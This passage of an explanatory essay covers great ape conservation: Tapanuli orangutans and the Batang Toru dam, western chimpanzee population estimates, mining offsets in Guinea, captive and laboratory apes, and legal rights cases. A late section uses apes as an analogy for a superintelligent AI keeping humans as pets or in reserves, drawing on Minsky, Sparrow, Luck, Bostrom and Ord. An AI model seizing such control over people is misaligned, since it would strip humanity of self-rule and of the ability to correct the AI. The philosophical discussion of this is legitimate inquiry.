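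Another explanation is that each project takes only a little land. After the floods, researchers at the Bandung Institute of Technology calculated how much of its watershed each company had converted: 1.6 percent for Agincourt, 0.4 percent for another company and 0.02 percent for the dam company, according to JPNN's *Pemerintah Diharap Memastikan Keberlanjutan Operasi Pertambangan PT AR*. They concluded that the companies' contribution to the disaster was insignificant.

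That may be right about the floods, since Meijaard and colleagues also say that even old forest can't hold a slope together in such extreme rain. But the same reasoning would be badly wrong about orangutans. A narrow strip of forest that joins two populations matters more than a larger area at the edge, as The Jakarta Post's *Saving Tapanuli orangutan a test for Indonesia’s ESG claims* (2026) argues. Small losses also add up. If four projects each cause two extra deaths a year, each kills less than 0.3 percent of the species, which its owners can honestly call small, but the eight deaths together exceed the seven that the species can bear.

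The burden of protection also falls mainly on people who live near the apes, while the benefits are spread across the world. *The Costs of Exclusion* described this conflict in Sabah in 2007, when about 60 percent of the state's orangutans lived outside protected areas, in forests that local communities and industries also used. At Batang Toru, conservation groups want a moratorium that would cover small farms and small-scale logging as well as industry. Including them makes sense because they cause most of the clearing, but a family that needs another field would be unable to clear one. Around Bwindi, tourism gives some local people a share of the benefit. Hadisiswoyo and others want the government to help people at Batang Toru earn a living in ways that keep the trees, such as growing crops among them.

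Local poverty cannot explain the dam or the mine, however, because large companies own them. The best explanation is that the people who care most about the orangutans don't make the decisions. Scientists and campaigners fought the dam for years. Some lost their jobs, one died in suspicious circumstances, and construction continued. When ministries later argued over the permits, their concerns were flood damage, contracts and investors' trust. The permits did not stay revoked for long even though the flood had killed more than a thousand people, so an argument about 58 orangutans would presumably have had less influence.

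People who want to save the Tapanuli orangutan could in theory pay those who control its forest to protect it, but they have too little to offer. The dam cost more than everyone spent on orangutan conservation in twenty years. Saving the species is inexpensive for humanity as a whole, but companies and ministries decide what happens at Batang Toru. For them, protecting the forest properly would have meant giving up a power plant, and a few million dollars from a charity would not have made up for it.

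## Western chimpanzees: living among farms, villages and mines

Tapanuli orangutans survive almost entirely in one forest, but western chimpanzees still live in eight West African countries, from Senegal to Ghana. Most of them live outside national parks, and many live within a few kilometres of a village. Their numbers apparently fell by 80 percent between 1990 and 2014, yet about 52,800 remained in 2015.

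### An 80 percent decline and 52,800 survivors

The figure for the decline comes from Kühl, Sop and colleagues (2017), in *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%*. They found 20 sites where surveyors had counted nests in two different years, estimated the yearly change at each site, and averaged the results, giving more weight to sites with more chimpanzees. One method gave a decline of 5.96 percent a year. Over 24 years this comes to

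1 − (1 − 0.0596)^24 ≈ 77 percent

A second method gave 83 percent, and averaging the two yearly rates gave 80 percent.

More than half of the sites showed a clear decline, but the overall rate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from practically no decline to 35 percent a year. Fourteen of the 20 sites were in Côte d'Ivoire, where people had cleared much of the forest for coffee, cocoa and palm oil. The country's Marahoué National Park had an estimated 1,407 chimpanzees in 1990 and now probably has none. Guinea's Fouta Djallon highlands, which had about 17,700 of the roughly 25,000 chimpanzees at all 20 sites, showed no clear trend between surveys in 1996 and 2011.

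Averaging yearly rates can also overstate the loss of animals. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 700 of 1,000 chimpanzees live in a stable population and the other 300 in one that shrinks by 20 percent a year. The weighted average decline is

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 = 6 percent a year

which would imply a loss of 77 percent after 24 years. But the stable population would still have its 700 animals and the other would have one or two, so the real loss would be 30 percent. The population sizes that Kühl and colleagues used came from different years, so their figure can't be corrected this simply. Still, the total loss could have been well below 80 percent.

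The number of surviving chimpanzees comes from Heinicke, Mundry and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing conservation planning for western chimpanzees using IUCN SSC A.P.E.S*. They used nest counts from 17,109 transects totalling nearly 11,000 kilometres and extended them to the whole range with a statistical model like the one for Bornean orangutans.

| Country | Estimated chimpanzees | 95 percent confidence interval | Share in national parks and similar reserves |
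|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 33,139 | 8,796–68,203 | 12% |
| Liberia | 6,050 | 2,902–13,690 | 14% |
| Sierra Leone | 5,925 | 1,951–12,668 | 31% |
| Senegal | 2,642 | 1,077–13,293 | 32% |
| Mali | 2,029 | 322–9,228 | 10% |
| Guinea-Bissau | 1,908 | 923–6,121 | 34% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1,093 | 329–3,299 | 50% |
| Ghana | 24 | 1–212 | 14% |
| Total | 52,811 | 17,577–96,564 | 17% |

Kühl and colleagues had put the total at about 35,000 by adding up surveys that covered only 40 percent of the range, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the population grew.

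The two findings are consistent because most of the surviving chimpanzees live outside the areas with the worst losses. Most of the evidence for the decline came from Côte d'Ivoire, which now has only 2 percent of the animals. Guinea has 63 percent, and its largest population showed no clear decline.

The 17 percent in the last row is the share of chimpanzees living in the parks, which cover about 9 percent of the range. Wessling and colleagues give 17 percent as the share of the range, which seems to be a mistake.

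### How chimpanzees live near people

Heinicke and colleagues estimate that 39 percent of western chimpanzees live within 5 kilometres of a settlement and 59 percent within 5 kilometres of a road. About 78 percent live in a mosaic of savanna and woodland, 16 percent in forest and 5 percent in cropland.

National parks can contain many farms and villages. Cantanhez National Park in Guinea-Bissau has about 200 villages and settlements with some 24,000 people, according to *Leprosy in wild chimpanzees*. It also has at least 12 chimpanzee communities of roughly 35 to 60 animals each. Twelve communities of that size would total 420 to 720 chimpanzees, or one for every 33 to 57 people.

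Chimpanzees cope with such places by changing what they eat, where they sleep and when they move about. *Chimpanzees Share Forbidden Fruit* reports that those at Bossou, a village in Guinea, ate 17 kinds of crop between 2003 and 2005. Adult males were the most likely to share crops taken in exposed places, perhaps to win favour with females. In Guinea-Bissau, many chimpanzees nest in oil palms, which farmers often leave standing when they clear other trees. At the edge of Kibale National Park in Uganda, cameras have filmed chimpanzees entering maize fields after dark, when they are less likely to meet farmers.

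Roads are more dangerous. When the Bossou chimpanzees crossed one, adult males tended to go first and last, apparently to protect the others. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues sequenced the genomes of five wild-born chimpanzees from Guinea-Bissau. One had died on a road, and the authorities had confiscated the other four from people keeping them illegally.

Chimpanzees keep away from people where they can. Staff of the conservation group Chimbo monitor chimpanzee food trees in the Boé region of Guinea-Bissau. In 2025 they came across chimpanzees on 36 percent of their tracks near Béli, the administrative centre, and on 91 to 100 percent in three other areas, according to Chimbo's *Chimpanzees and motorbikes* (2026). *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* (Degrève, Erazo and colleagues, 2026) reports that chimpanzees on Mount Nimba in Guinea mostly used steep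 slopes above 750 metres. Hunters reach these slopes too, and the study's models predict that encounters are most likely at high elevations.

### Effects on health and breeding

At Fongoli in Senegal, a group of 31 chimpanzees shares its savanna with gold miners, herders and people who harvest one of its main fruits to sell in cities. *Gastrointestinal parasites in West African chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus) in Fongoli* (Sy, N'da and colleagues, 2025) reports on droppings from 17 of the animals. They had an average of about six kinds of intestinal parasite, compared with 3.3 in an earlier study of chimpanzees living among farms in Uganda. Coccidia, single-celled parasites that livestock can spread, turned up in 94 percent of the animals, up from 23 percent in a 2018 study.

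Other results were less worrying. The range of parasites had changed little since the first survey, done before gold mining intensified. The Fongoli chimpanzees also had about as many kinds of worm as chimpanzees in Niokolo-Koba, a Senegalese national park. The samples came from less than three weeks of one dry season, and the researchers did not test whether the parasites made the animals ill.

Chimpanzees in Cantanhez have leprosy, but so do some at Taï in Côte d'Ivoire, a park with no villages or farms inside it. Living among villages therefore can't fully explain the disease.

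Births and deaths matter more to a population's future than parasites do, but researchers can measure them only where they can recognize individual animals. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that usually fewer than half of young chimpanzees survive to breeding age, although this varies between populations. In most places where chimpanzees live among farms, nobody knows whether enough young survive to sustain the population.

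Repeated nest counts could reveal a decline, but local estimates are often too imprecise. For Cufada, another park in Guinea-Bissau, *Population Status of Pan troglodytes verus in Lagoas de Cufada Natural Park* (Carvalho, Marques and Vicente, 2013) calculated that a nest lasts about 294 days, with a very wide margin of error, and estimated the population at 137 chimpanzees, with a range of 51 to 390. Another team used marked nests and estimated 300.

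### Why people tolerate chimpanzees, and when they stop

The Fulani, the largest ethnic group in the Fouta Djallon, traditionally regard chimpanzees as the ancestors of humans and do not kill or eat them. Most people at Bossou are Manon, who treat the chimpanzees there as a totem, an animal connected with their own ancestors. People in Guinea-Bissau don't seem to eat chimpanzees either.

Belief is only part of the explanation. Much of the land where these chimpanzees live has been worth little to outsiders. Farmers in the Fouta Djallon mostly work small plots, and Guinea had not developed industrial agriculture on the scale of Côte d'Ivoire's when Kühl and colleagues wrote. People who shared the land with chimpanzees lost some fruit and maize, but they did not have to give up a plantation.

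Some people also earn money from living chimpanzees. According to Boursorama's *Au Sénégal*, a research project at Fongoli employs five local people, including Michel Sadiakhou, who left the gold mines and has worked there since 2009. Visitors brought some income to Bossou too. But few places in West Africa have the roads and hotels for the kind of tourism that pays for mountain gorilla conservation, so such income can't sustain people's tolerance of chimpanzees across the whole range.

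A taboo against eating chimpanzees doesn't stop people from killing them for other reasons or from clearing the forest. In Cantanhez nobody hunts them for food, but farmers sometimes kill them for taking crops. The losses matter more to a farmer who grows fruit or cashews for sale than to one living near chimpanzees that mostly eat wild figs.

Kühl and colleagues report that these taboos are weakening as traditions change, as people with other beliefs move in, and as hunters run out of other large animals. On Mount Nimba, law and local custom forbid killing chimpanzees, but some hunters come from outside the region. They mostly hunt smaller mammals, but their snares and gunfire can still injure chimpanzees or drive them away.

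Attacks on children can end people's tolerance of chimpanzees faster than anything else. In September 2024 a chimpanzee at Bossou killed a baby whose mother was working in a field, and angry villagers ransacked the research station. Scientists had worked at Bossou for almost fifty years, and the village was one of the best-known examples of people and chimpanzees living together.

### Bossou

The Bossou chimpanzees became famous for cracking nuts with stone hammers and anvils. They live on small hills around the village, and about 6 kilometres of savanna separates them from the nearest large forest, in the Nimba mountains. Researchers have followed the group since 1976, which makes its decline unusually easy to trace:

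| Year | Chimpanzees at Bossou |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 21 |
| 2003–05 | between 12 and 22 |
| 2012–13 | 12 or 13 |
| 2025 | 3 |

The first figure comes from *Reliable long-term individual variation in wild chimpanzee technological efficiency*, and the third from *Activity and Habitat Use of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus)*. According to *Old age variably impacts chimpanzee engagement and efficiency in stone tool use*, the group stayed at around 20 chimpanzees for many years, until a flu-like epidemic killed five in 2002 and the group declined and could not recover.

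The epidemic alone doesn't explain why the group failed to recover. Young female chimpanzees usually leave the group they were born in and join another, so a group needs females from outside to replace them. Heinicke and colleagues cite research from 2011 which found that no female had joined the Bossou group for 30 years, or since about 1981. The group still kept its size for another two decades because the adults already there survived and kept breeding.

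In November 2020 the group's last fertile female gave birth. Bah and Lozano (2020) reported this as a sign of hope in *Baby chimp gives hope for Guinea's famous ape tribe*, but one infant could not restore the group. Fana, a female born around 1951, died alone in 2022 (*Oldest chimp from renown Guinean group dies*, 2022). Conservationists have worked on a corridor of trees across the savanna (IUCN A.P.E.S. Portal, *Bossou*), but it has not rebuilt the group.

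### Bulindi

Bulindi, in western Uganda, is similar, but its chimpanzees, which belong to the eastern subspecies, still have other chimpanzee communities nearby. *Running the Risk*, a study of how they cross roads, reports that more than 260 chimpanzees in at least ten communities live in this area, between two forest reserves. Since the 1990s, people have turned most of the forest outside the reserves into farmland. In 2014 the district had 156 people per square kilometre, about seven times the density in Cantanhez.

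A young female from Bulindi can therefore still find another group, if she can cross the farms and roads in between. This makes the population less fragile than the one at Bossou. But the strips of forest belong mostly to small landowners, who can earn more by selling the timber and planting sugar cane than by leaving the trees standing. Chimpanzees in this part of Uganda have also killed several small children. Unlike the gorillas at Bwindi, these chimpanzees do not bring in money, so local people have much less reason to accept the risks.

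### Mines and railways in Guinea

Outsiders now value the land in the Fouta Djallon because it has the world's largest deposits of bauxite, the ore that yields aluminium. Companies dig the bauxite from open pits, which removes all the vegetation. The chimpanzees that lived there can't simply move into the territories of neighbouring groups. In one bauxite concession at Sangarédi, the estimated number of chimpanzees fell from 266 in 2008 to 174 in 2014, although the nest counts themselves showed no clear trend.

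Iron ore mining threatens chimpanzees in the south-east. The government removed a mining area from the Mount Nimba World Heritage site, and the conservation group Re:wild reports that the concession overlaps with chimpanzee habitat. About 89 chimpanzees live in the two communities that Degrève and colleagues studied nearby.

Railways and roads can do damage far from the mines. Stefanie Heinicke and colleagues identified two main populations of western chimpanzees, one centred on the Fouta Djallon and the other stretching from south-eastern Guinea through Liberia to Taï. The links between them are already weak, including those across the upper Niger basin. A new railway now runs more than 600 kilometres across southern Guinea, from the Simandou iron mine to the coast. About 10 percent of all western chimpanzees also live within 25 kilometres of four other planned transport corridors. In Mongabay's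 *Western chimp numbers revised up to 53000 but development threats loom* (2019), Heinicke suggested that planners could use her team's map to route roads around the areas with the most chimpanzees.

A company that can't avoid harming chimpanzees may promise an offset, protecting others elsewhere to make up for the loss. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's lender to private companies, requires its clients to consult a task force of ape specialists if their projects might affect great apes. The largest offset so far is Moyen-Bafing National Park in the Fouta Djallon, which two bauxite companies agreed to help pay for. The park was created in 2021, according to the Wild Chimpanzee Foundation's *Annual Report 2024*. It protects more western chimpanzees than any other park, according to Re:wild's *New report highlights challenges and opportunities*.

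Protecting many chimpanzees is not the same as making up for those that a mine destroys. The gain from an offset is the difference between the number alive with the park and the number that would have been alive without it. Surveyors estimated about 4,700 chimpanzees in the Bafing area in 2014. If they would otherwise have declined by 1 percent a year, a park that kept their number steady for 20 years would have gained

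4,700 − 4,700 × 0.99^20 ≈ 860 chimpanzees

If the number of chimpanzees would have stayed steady without the park, the park would add none and would not make up for the mines' damage. This is a serious possibility, because the surveys of 1996 and 2011 found no clear decline in the Fouta Djallon. But more mining, roads and settlers could soon threaten land that was safe before, and a park might then save many chimpanzees.

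Nobody seems to have published evidence that Moyen-Bafing has produced such a gain, and the park may be too new to show one. A report by ape specialists, announced by IUCN, uses the park as a case study and recommends changes so that offsets achieve a true "net gain" for the apes. The park also needs money for as long as the damage from the mines lasts. In 2025 Guinea revoked the mining licence of Guinea Alumina Corporation, one of the two companies, so its share of the money may have to come from someone else.

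### Stable coexistence or slow disappearance

Weekly sightings of chimpanzees near a village are weak evidence that the population will last. Suppose 100 adults live among farms, none of their young survive, and 4 percent of the adults die each year. After 20 years 44 would still be alive, and after 40 years about 20. A villager could live from childhood to old age with chimpanzees always nearby. Bossou is a real example of this kind of decline.

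For this reason, Debetencourt (2023) recommends checking whether groups are stable in composition and produce enough young, instead of relying on counts alone. It also matters whether females can still move between groups and whether the forest is still shrinking. Physics World describes research by Heinicke and colleagues suggesting that western chimpanzees tend to disappear where a forest shrinks by more than 10 percent.

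By these standards, the chimpanzees of the Fouta Djallon and the surrounding region come closest to stable coexistence. There are more than 33,000 of them in one connected population, and most of their human neighbours don't eat them. The last chimpanzees of Ghana and the small isolated groups in Côte d'Ivoire are more likely to be disappearing slowly. The chimpanzees of Cantanhez, Fongoli and Bulindi could either continue to coexist with people or disappear. They have adapted well to people so far, but they cannot adapt to the loss of all their trees, and Malay Mail (2026) describes the gold rush around Fongoli as a new threat to a group that had long coexisted with people.

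## Apes in zoos, laboratories and sanctuaries

The chimpanzees of Fongoli find their own food and decide for themselves where to sleep and whom to travel with. Several thousand other great apes live in captivity, where people feed them, house them and decide whether they breed. These apes are safe from hunters and loggers, and some live to ages that few wild apes reach. Some writers on AI have imagined a similar future for humans, as the pets of machines or in reserves that machines look after.

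### How many apes people keep

The most recent worldwide figures seem to be those for 2020 in *The Welfare and Status of Captive Apes*. Farmer, Unwin and Caurant collected them from databases, annual reports and individual institutions. The table adds up their counts for zoos, rescue centres and sanctuaries. The American figures also include laboratories and private owners.

| Region | Chimpanzees | Gorillas | Orangutans | Bonobos |
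|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,403 | 350 | 267 | 90 |
| Africa | 1,314 | 80 | 1 | 70 |
| Europe | 941 | 449 | 339 | 134 |
| Asia | 440 | 28 | 1,285 | 6 |
| Latin America, Australia, New Zealand | 217 | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Total | 4,315 | 938 | 1,923 | 300 |

That makes about 7,500 great apes, less than 1 percent of the number in the wild. The true figure is higher because many zoos don't report to any database. For example, the main database listed 53 chimpanzees in African zoos, while one rescue centre knew of 27 in Ivory Coast alone.

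Most apes in accredited Western zoos were born in captivity, but African and Asian sanctuaries mainly take in orphans and confiscated pets. About 90 percent of the confiscated animals that reach members of the Pan African Sanctuary Alliance arrive malnourished and ill. Sanctuaries in the countries where chimpanzees live wild held 797 of them in 2011 and 971 in 2020. Farmer and colleagues suspect that poaching increased, though more active rescue teams would also have raised the numbers.

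### How zoos decide which apes breed

Accredited American zoos manage each kind of great ape as one population, under a programme called a Species Survival Plan, and European zoos have similar programmes. A coordinator keeps a studbook, which records every animal's parents, offspring and moves. The coordinator and a group of advisers use the studbook to recommend which animals should breed together and which should go to another zoo.

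Their main genetic measure is mean kinship, an animal's average relatedness to every animal in the population, including itself. An animal's kinship with itself is normally 0.5. Its kinship with a parent or offspring is 0.25, and with an unrelated animal it is 0. Suppose a population of 100 gorillas includes a male with 20 living offspring and no other relatives. His mean kinship is

(0.5 + 20 × 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.055

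In a zoo population of 100 apes, a female with no living relatives has a mean kinship of 0.005, which is her kinship with herself (0.5) divided by 100. The breeding coordinator will want her to breed, because her genes would otherwise disappear with her, and will want a male with many relatives to stop. Breeding programs commonly aim to keep 90 percent of the founders' genetic diversity for a century.

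For the breeding programme, space matters as much as genes, because every infant will need a place to live for decades. Females that aren't meant to breed usually get contraceptives, often the same pills or implants that women use. Gorillas are especially hard to house because about half of the infants are male, but a group usually has only one adult male. Zoos therefore keep many of the other males in all-male groups. The apes still have some control over breeding, since keepers can put two of them together but can't make them mate.

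### What American laboratories did with chimpanzees

American laboratories used chimpanzees for nearly a hundred years, according to National Geographic's *Boom in Retiring Lab Chimpanzees Fills New Sanctuaries With Apes*. Lloyd (2016), in a Duke University thesis, adds that the Air Force kept some for space programme experiments. Chimpanzees were most useful for research on hepatitis B and C. In 1986 the NIH started breeding them for AIDS research, and the research population eventually reached about 1,500, according to National Geographic's *What do we owe former lab chimps?*. But chimpanzees infected with HIV rarely become ill, so they turned out to be poor substitutes for people in AIDS research.

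In 2000 Congress passed a law that required lifetime care for retired research chimpanzees, and two years later the government hired a charity, Chimp Haven in Louisiana, to run a sanctuary for them. Research on chimpanzees continued, and in 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, examined whether it was necessary. Its committee proposed three conditions for biomedical experiments: no other method would work, the experiment would be unethical to perform on humans, and giving it up would seriously slow progress against a dangerous or disabling disease. The committee concluded that most current research did not meet these conditions. It did not recommend a ban, and its members could not agree on whether developing a hepatitis C vaccine still required chimpanzees.

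From 2013 the NIH held 50 chimpanzees in reserve for a public health emergency and planned to retire the rest. In two years researchers made one request to use a chimpanzee, which they withdrew (Grens, *Retirement for All NIH Chimps*). In November 2015 the NIH stopped supporting any biomedical research on chimpanzees (NIH, *Chimpanzee Management Program*). The same year, the US Fish and Wildlife Service extended the full protection of the Endangered Species Act to captive chimpanzees, which made invasive research difficult for private laboratories too.

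A spokeswoman for the Texas Biomedical Research Institute objected, telling The Texas Tribune that chimpanzees had been critical for treatments of hepatitis, HIV and Ebola, and that those at the institute already had the best possible care. Public sympathy for chimpanzees clearly helped to end the research, but by 2015 hardly any researchers were asking to use them, so ending it meant giving up little. The committee's conditions would have allowed a painful experiment if it had been useful enough.

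### Where the American chimpanzees are now

Farmer and colleagues give these numbers for all captive chimpanzees in the United States:

| Kept by | 2011 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical laboratories | 962 | 310 |
| Accredited sanctuaries | 522 | 659 |
| Accredited zoos | 261 | 244 |
| Unaccredited zoos and sanctuaries | 106 | 154 |
| Pet owners, dealers and trainers | 80 | 36 |
| Total | 1,931 | 1,403 |

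The laboratories have given up many more apes since then. The last large dispute concerned a group at the Alamogordo Primate Facility, on an Air Force base in New Mexico. The NIH had decided that these apes were too frail to travel, and its officials stressed the apes' close bonds with each other and their carers. Animal welfare groups objected. In November 2024 the NIH reversed its decision because more than half of the carers expected to leave by the following July, according to Michigan Public (2024).

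One chimpanzee, Patricia, died during the move, probably from the anaesthetic. The other 21 reached Chimp Haven, according to Michigan Public's *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven* (2025). They included Al and Kamaka, two wild-born males in their fifties who had apparently never lived with females in captivity. A small number of NIH chimpanzees remain at two centres in Texas, some because they are attached to a companion too frail to move. The campaign group Rise for Animals claims that about forty are still at the centre that belongs to the MD Anderson Cancer Center.

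American sanctuaries don't breed their retired chimpanzees, and Chimp Haven has put contraceptives in the females' frozen bananas. Farmer and colleagues expect the sanctuary population to shrink as it ages and eventually die out. The people who run these sanctuaries care a great deal about the animals and have good reasons not to produce more chimpanzees that can never live in the wild. A dominant species can therefore treat every member of a population well and still cause the population to die out.

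### Health and behaviour in captivity

Many of the Alamogordo chimpanzees were in their fifties and sixties. Captivity had kept them safe from the dangers that kill most wild chimpanzees before they can breed. But it also brings problems, including heart disease, a leading cause of death among adult great apes in zoos. Born Free USA, which campaigns against keeping great apes in zoos, claims in *Our Captive Cousins* (2025) that they die young there, but any comparison with wild lifespans depends heavily on which wild population it uses and whether it counts infants.

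The quality of care makes a large difference. Farmer and colleagues report that 2 percent of the apes in the African sanctuaries died in 2020. They contrast this with Chinese facilities that imported chimpanzees from Africa, and where more than half of the chimpanzees that died were under ten. The first figure is a yearly death rate and the second describes ages at death, so they are not directly comparable. Still, chimpanzees can live past fifty, so this many deaths before the age of ten is a bad sign.

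Apes that live long in captivity may still behave abnormally. In 2011 the primatologists Lucy Birkett and Nicholas Newton-Fisher reported that all 40 chimpanzees they had watched at six zoos showed some abnormal behaviour, such as rocking, plucking out hair or eating faeces, though most of the animals behaved normally most of the time.

Clay, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in U.S. Zoos, Sanctuaries, and Research Facilities*, surveyed institutions about the behaviour of 1,122 chimpanzees. Those raised by their mothers were more likely to build nests and to groom others. Nest-building was more common in zoos and sanctuaries than in research centres, but tool use was more common in research centres. A chimpanzee's behaviour therefore seems to depend on how it was raised as well as where it lives now.

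Apes also seem to need some control over their surroundings. In a survey, zoo experts rated great apes' ability to avoid one another among the most important conditions for their welfare. At the Center for Great Apes in Florida, raised tunnels connect the enclosures, and twelve adult male orangutans take turns in eleven of the enclosures. They can also choose whether to sleep indoors.

### What happens to apes that people release

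Indonesian centres released more than 600 orangutans between 2007 and 2017 and still held about 1,000 in 2020, because rescuers kept bringing in new ones. Some released apes have done well. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that a Grauer's gorilla released in Virunga National Park was raising an infant. But nobody has a reliable overall survival rate for released apes, partly because many disappear from view in dense forest.

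Release can also harm the animal. An ape used to regular meals must cope with fruit shortages, predators and hostile neighbours, and may fight with wild apes or infect them. IUCN guidelines therefore put the survival of the wild population before the welfare of the individual. For most of the American research chimpanzees, a good sanctuary is the most freedom that people can still offer. They could not be released because they never learned to feed themselves in a forest and some carry human viruses.

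### Attempts to give apes legal rights

The philosophers Paola Cavalieri and Peter Singer started the Great Ape Project in 1993 to demand that great apes have the rights to life, liberty and protection from torture. Lawyers later sought liberty for apes in court through habeas corpus, a procedure that makes a jailer justify a prisoner's detention. They succeeded in Argentina in 2016, when a judge ordered the release of Cecilia, a chimpanzee who lived alone in a zoo in Mendoza. She went to a Brazilian sanctuary connected with the Great Ape Project.

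American courts have ruled against the Nonhuman Rights Project, a legal campaign group that brought its first suits for chimpanzees in New York in 2013. An appeals court rejected one of the suits the next year, on the grounds that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. In 2015 a New York judge also ruled against the group, but called its efforts understandable and said they might one day succeed.

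The most recent case, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, concerned seven chimpanzees at a zoo in Michigan. The state's Court of Appeals ruled against them in October 2025, in an opinion by Judge Matthew Ackerman (2025). The court gave three main reasons. First, the common law, as the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone described it, treats animals as property. Second, the court reasoned that people give up some of their natural liberty to live under shared laws, and chimpanzees can't make that exchange. Third, it held that an exception for intelligent animals would have "no natural stopping point", as quoted in Daily Press' *Court* (2025).

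On 17 July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, without ruling on any of these reasons (*Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026)). Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, arguing that the second reason would also deny rights to people who can't make decisions for themselves because of age or illness. A defender of the ruling could answer that such people belong to a species whose members normally can. But that would make the case depend on the animal's species, so evidence about chimpanzees' minds could never change the result.

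The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) asked the court in August to reconsider its decision, noting that Hawaii's supreme court had agreed in June to hear a similar case about two elephants.

If the group had won, the Michigan chimpanzees would have gained less than the word "liberty" suggests. The group wanted to move them to an accredited sanctuary, where staff would still control their food, company and breeding. The chimpanzees would have had better keepers, but still no say in choosing them.

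### How much the apes still decide for themselves

Apes lose autonomy by degrees as people take over more of their lives:

| Setting | What people control | What the apes still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged forest | Whether the forest remains | Food, movement, companions and mates |
| Managed reserve | Also boundaries, visitors and medical treatment | Much the same, within the boundaries |
| Sanctuary | Also food, living space and group membership; usually no breeding | Whom to approach or avoid, sometimes which enclosure to use |
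| Zoo | Also which animals may breed, transfers and public display | Much the same as in a sanctuary, often in less space |

A mountain gorilla in a managed reserve has lost its privacy and most chances of moving elsewhere, but it has the guards and vets who helped its population recover. An ape moved to a sanctuary loses far more, because it no longer finds its own food or joins a group of its choice. Sanctuaries and zoos are harder to compare. An ape in a zoo may lose a companion because a coordinator wants to improve the population's genetics, but it may also raise young, which most sanctuary apes can't.

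Some captive apes apparently want to get out. Justice Welch's dissent repeats the story of Bruno, a laboratory chimpanzee who had learned some American Sign Language. When a visiting researcher asked his name, Bruno signed "KEY OUT" and crouched by the cage door. This is one man's account, and scientists disagree about how much signing apes understand, but it is easy to believe that Bruno was asking to be let out.

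Even the apes at the top of the table have no control over whether their forest remains. A gorilla in the Minkébé forest may never meet a person and still lose its home because of a decision made in Libreville. Russell's gorilla problem is about this kind of control over the future, which is different from daily freedom.

### Humans as pets

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that this would be a disaster however kind the owners were. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices in ways the other can't effectively contest. On this view, someone whose kind master lets him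 do as he likes is still unfree, because he can do so only while the master allows it.

Sparrow doubts that people would be free even if an AI asked them what they wanted and then did it. A government's power is compatible with freedom because citizens can overthrow it as a last resort, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He also considers an AI designed so that it could never want to act against people, but doubts that anyone could impose such limits. People would also be stuck with the AI's fixed idea of their interests, even if it turned out to be wrong.

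Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, however, has said that people would want to be "the family pet". Luck (2024) quotes him in *Freedom, AI and God* and tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. God could also interfere in human choices, and people could not remove God from power. If domination is reason enough not to want a friendly AI, it is also reason enough not to want God to exist. Anyone who would welcome a good God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

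The comparison with God shows that many people don't treat domination as the worst of evils. It won't persuade someone who would rather there were no God, and it supports accepting the AI only if the AI is as reliably good as believers take God to be. Believers usually think God cannot become cruel, but people would have to make the AI good and might fail. Sparrow's argument is strongest as an account of the freedom people would lose. Whether that loss outweighs safety and comfort depends on how much freedom matters, which his definition of freedom can't settle.

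### Why survival could still be a catastrophe

Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover extinction, the clearest example, but also futures in which people survive yet can never recover what they have lost.

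An invented example shows why. Suppose an AI keeps 10 million people in a pleasant reserve for a million years, and each lives for 80 years. The number of lives is

10 million × 1 million ÷ 80 = 125 billion

This is roughly as many people as have ever lived. If humanity could otherwise have kept a population of 10 billion for the same period, there would have been 125 trillion lives, a thousand times more. Anyone who judges the reserve by what humanity could have become will think almost everything has been lost, even though nobody in it suffers. The smaller number of lives is only part of the loss, because people in the reserve also could not correct the AI's mistakes or attempt anything it did not allow. Both definitions require permanence. A tyranny that collapses after a century may be terrible, but humanity can still recover from it.

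One reply is that nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the missing trillions are no loss to anyone and the reserve should be judged by how its inhabitants live. If they are healthy, safe and content, they may be better off than most people in history, who also had little say in how their rulers governed them. Another reply is that the AIs might live valuable lives themselves. Bostrom refers to intelligent life from Earth rather than to humans, so a flourishing machine civilisation might fulfil some of that potential if the machines have experiences that matter morally.

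The first reply works better for apes than for people. Wild apes compete for rank and form alliances, but as far as anyone knows they don't make laws, hold elections or plan for their great-grandchildren. A gorilla in Bwindi presumably doesn't know that officials in Kampala set the price of visiting it. Humans in a reserve would know who ruled them, and Sparrow thinks they would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how the AI might react. They would lose political self-rule, and if machines made every important discovery, they might also lose the sense that their work mattered.

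Some people would gladly accept those losses in return for comfort and safety, as Wozniak's remark suggests. But their descendants would also live in the reserve, without having agreed to it and with no way to leave.

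## What the ape cases share and where they differ

People have harmed all six of these wild ape populations, for different reasons and with different amounts of help for the survivors:

| Population | Main causes of loss | Was the harm intended? | Who gained | What sparing the apes would have cost | Protection given | Numbers then and now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornean orangutans | Killing (probably), forest clearance | Killing yes, clearance no | Villagers, timber and palm oil companies, their customers | Plantation and timber income, some meat and crops | Parks on about a fifth of the range | 148,500 fewer in 2015 than in 1999 |
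| Grauer's gorillas | Hunting around mines and during war | Yes, mostly for meat | Miners, armed groups, ore traders | Other food for miners, control of armed groups | Parks that rangers often can't patrol, community forests | 16,900 (1994–95), 6,800 (2015–19) |
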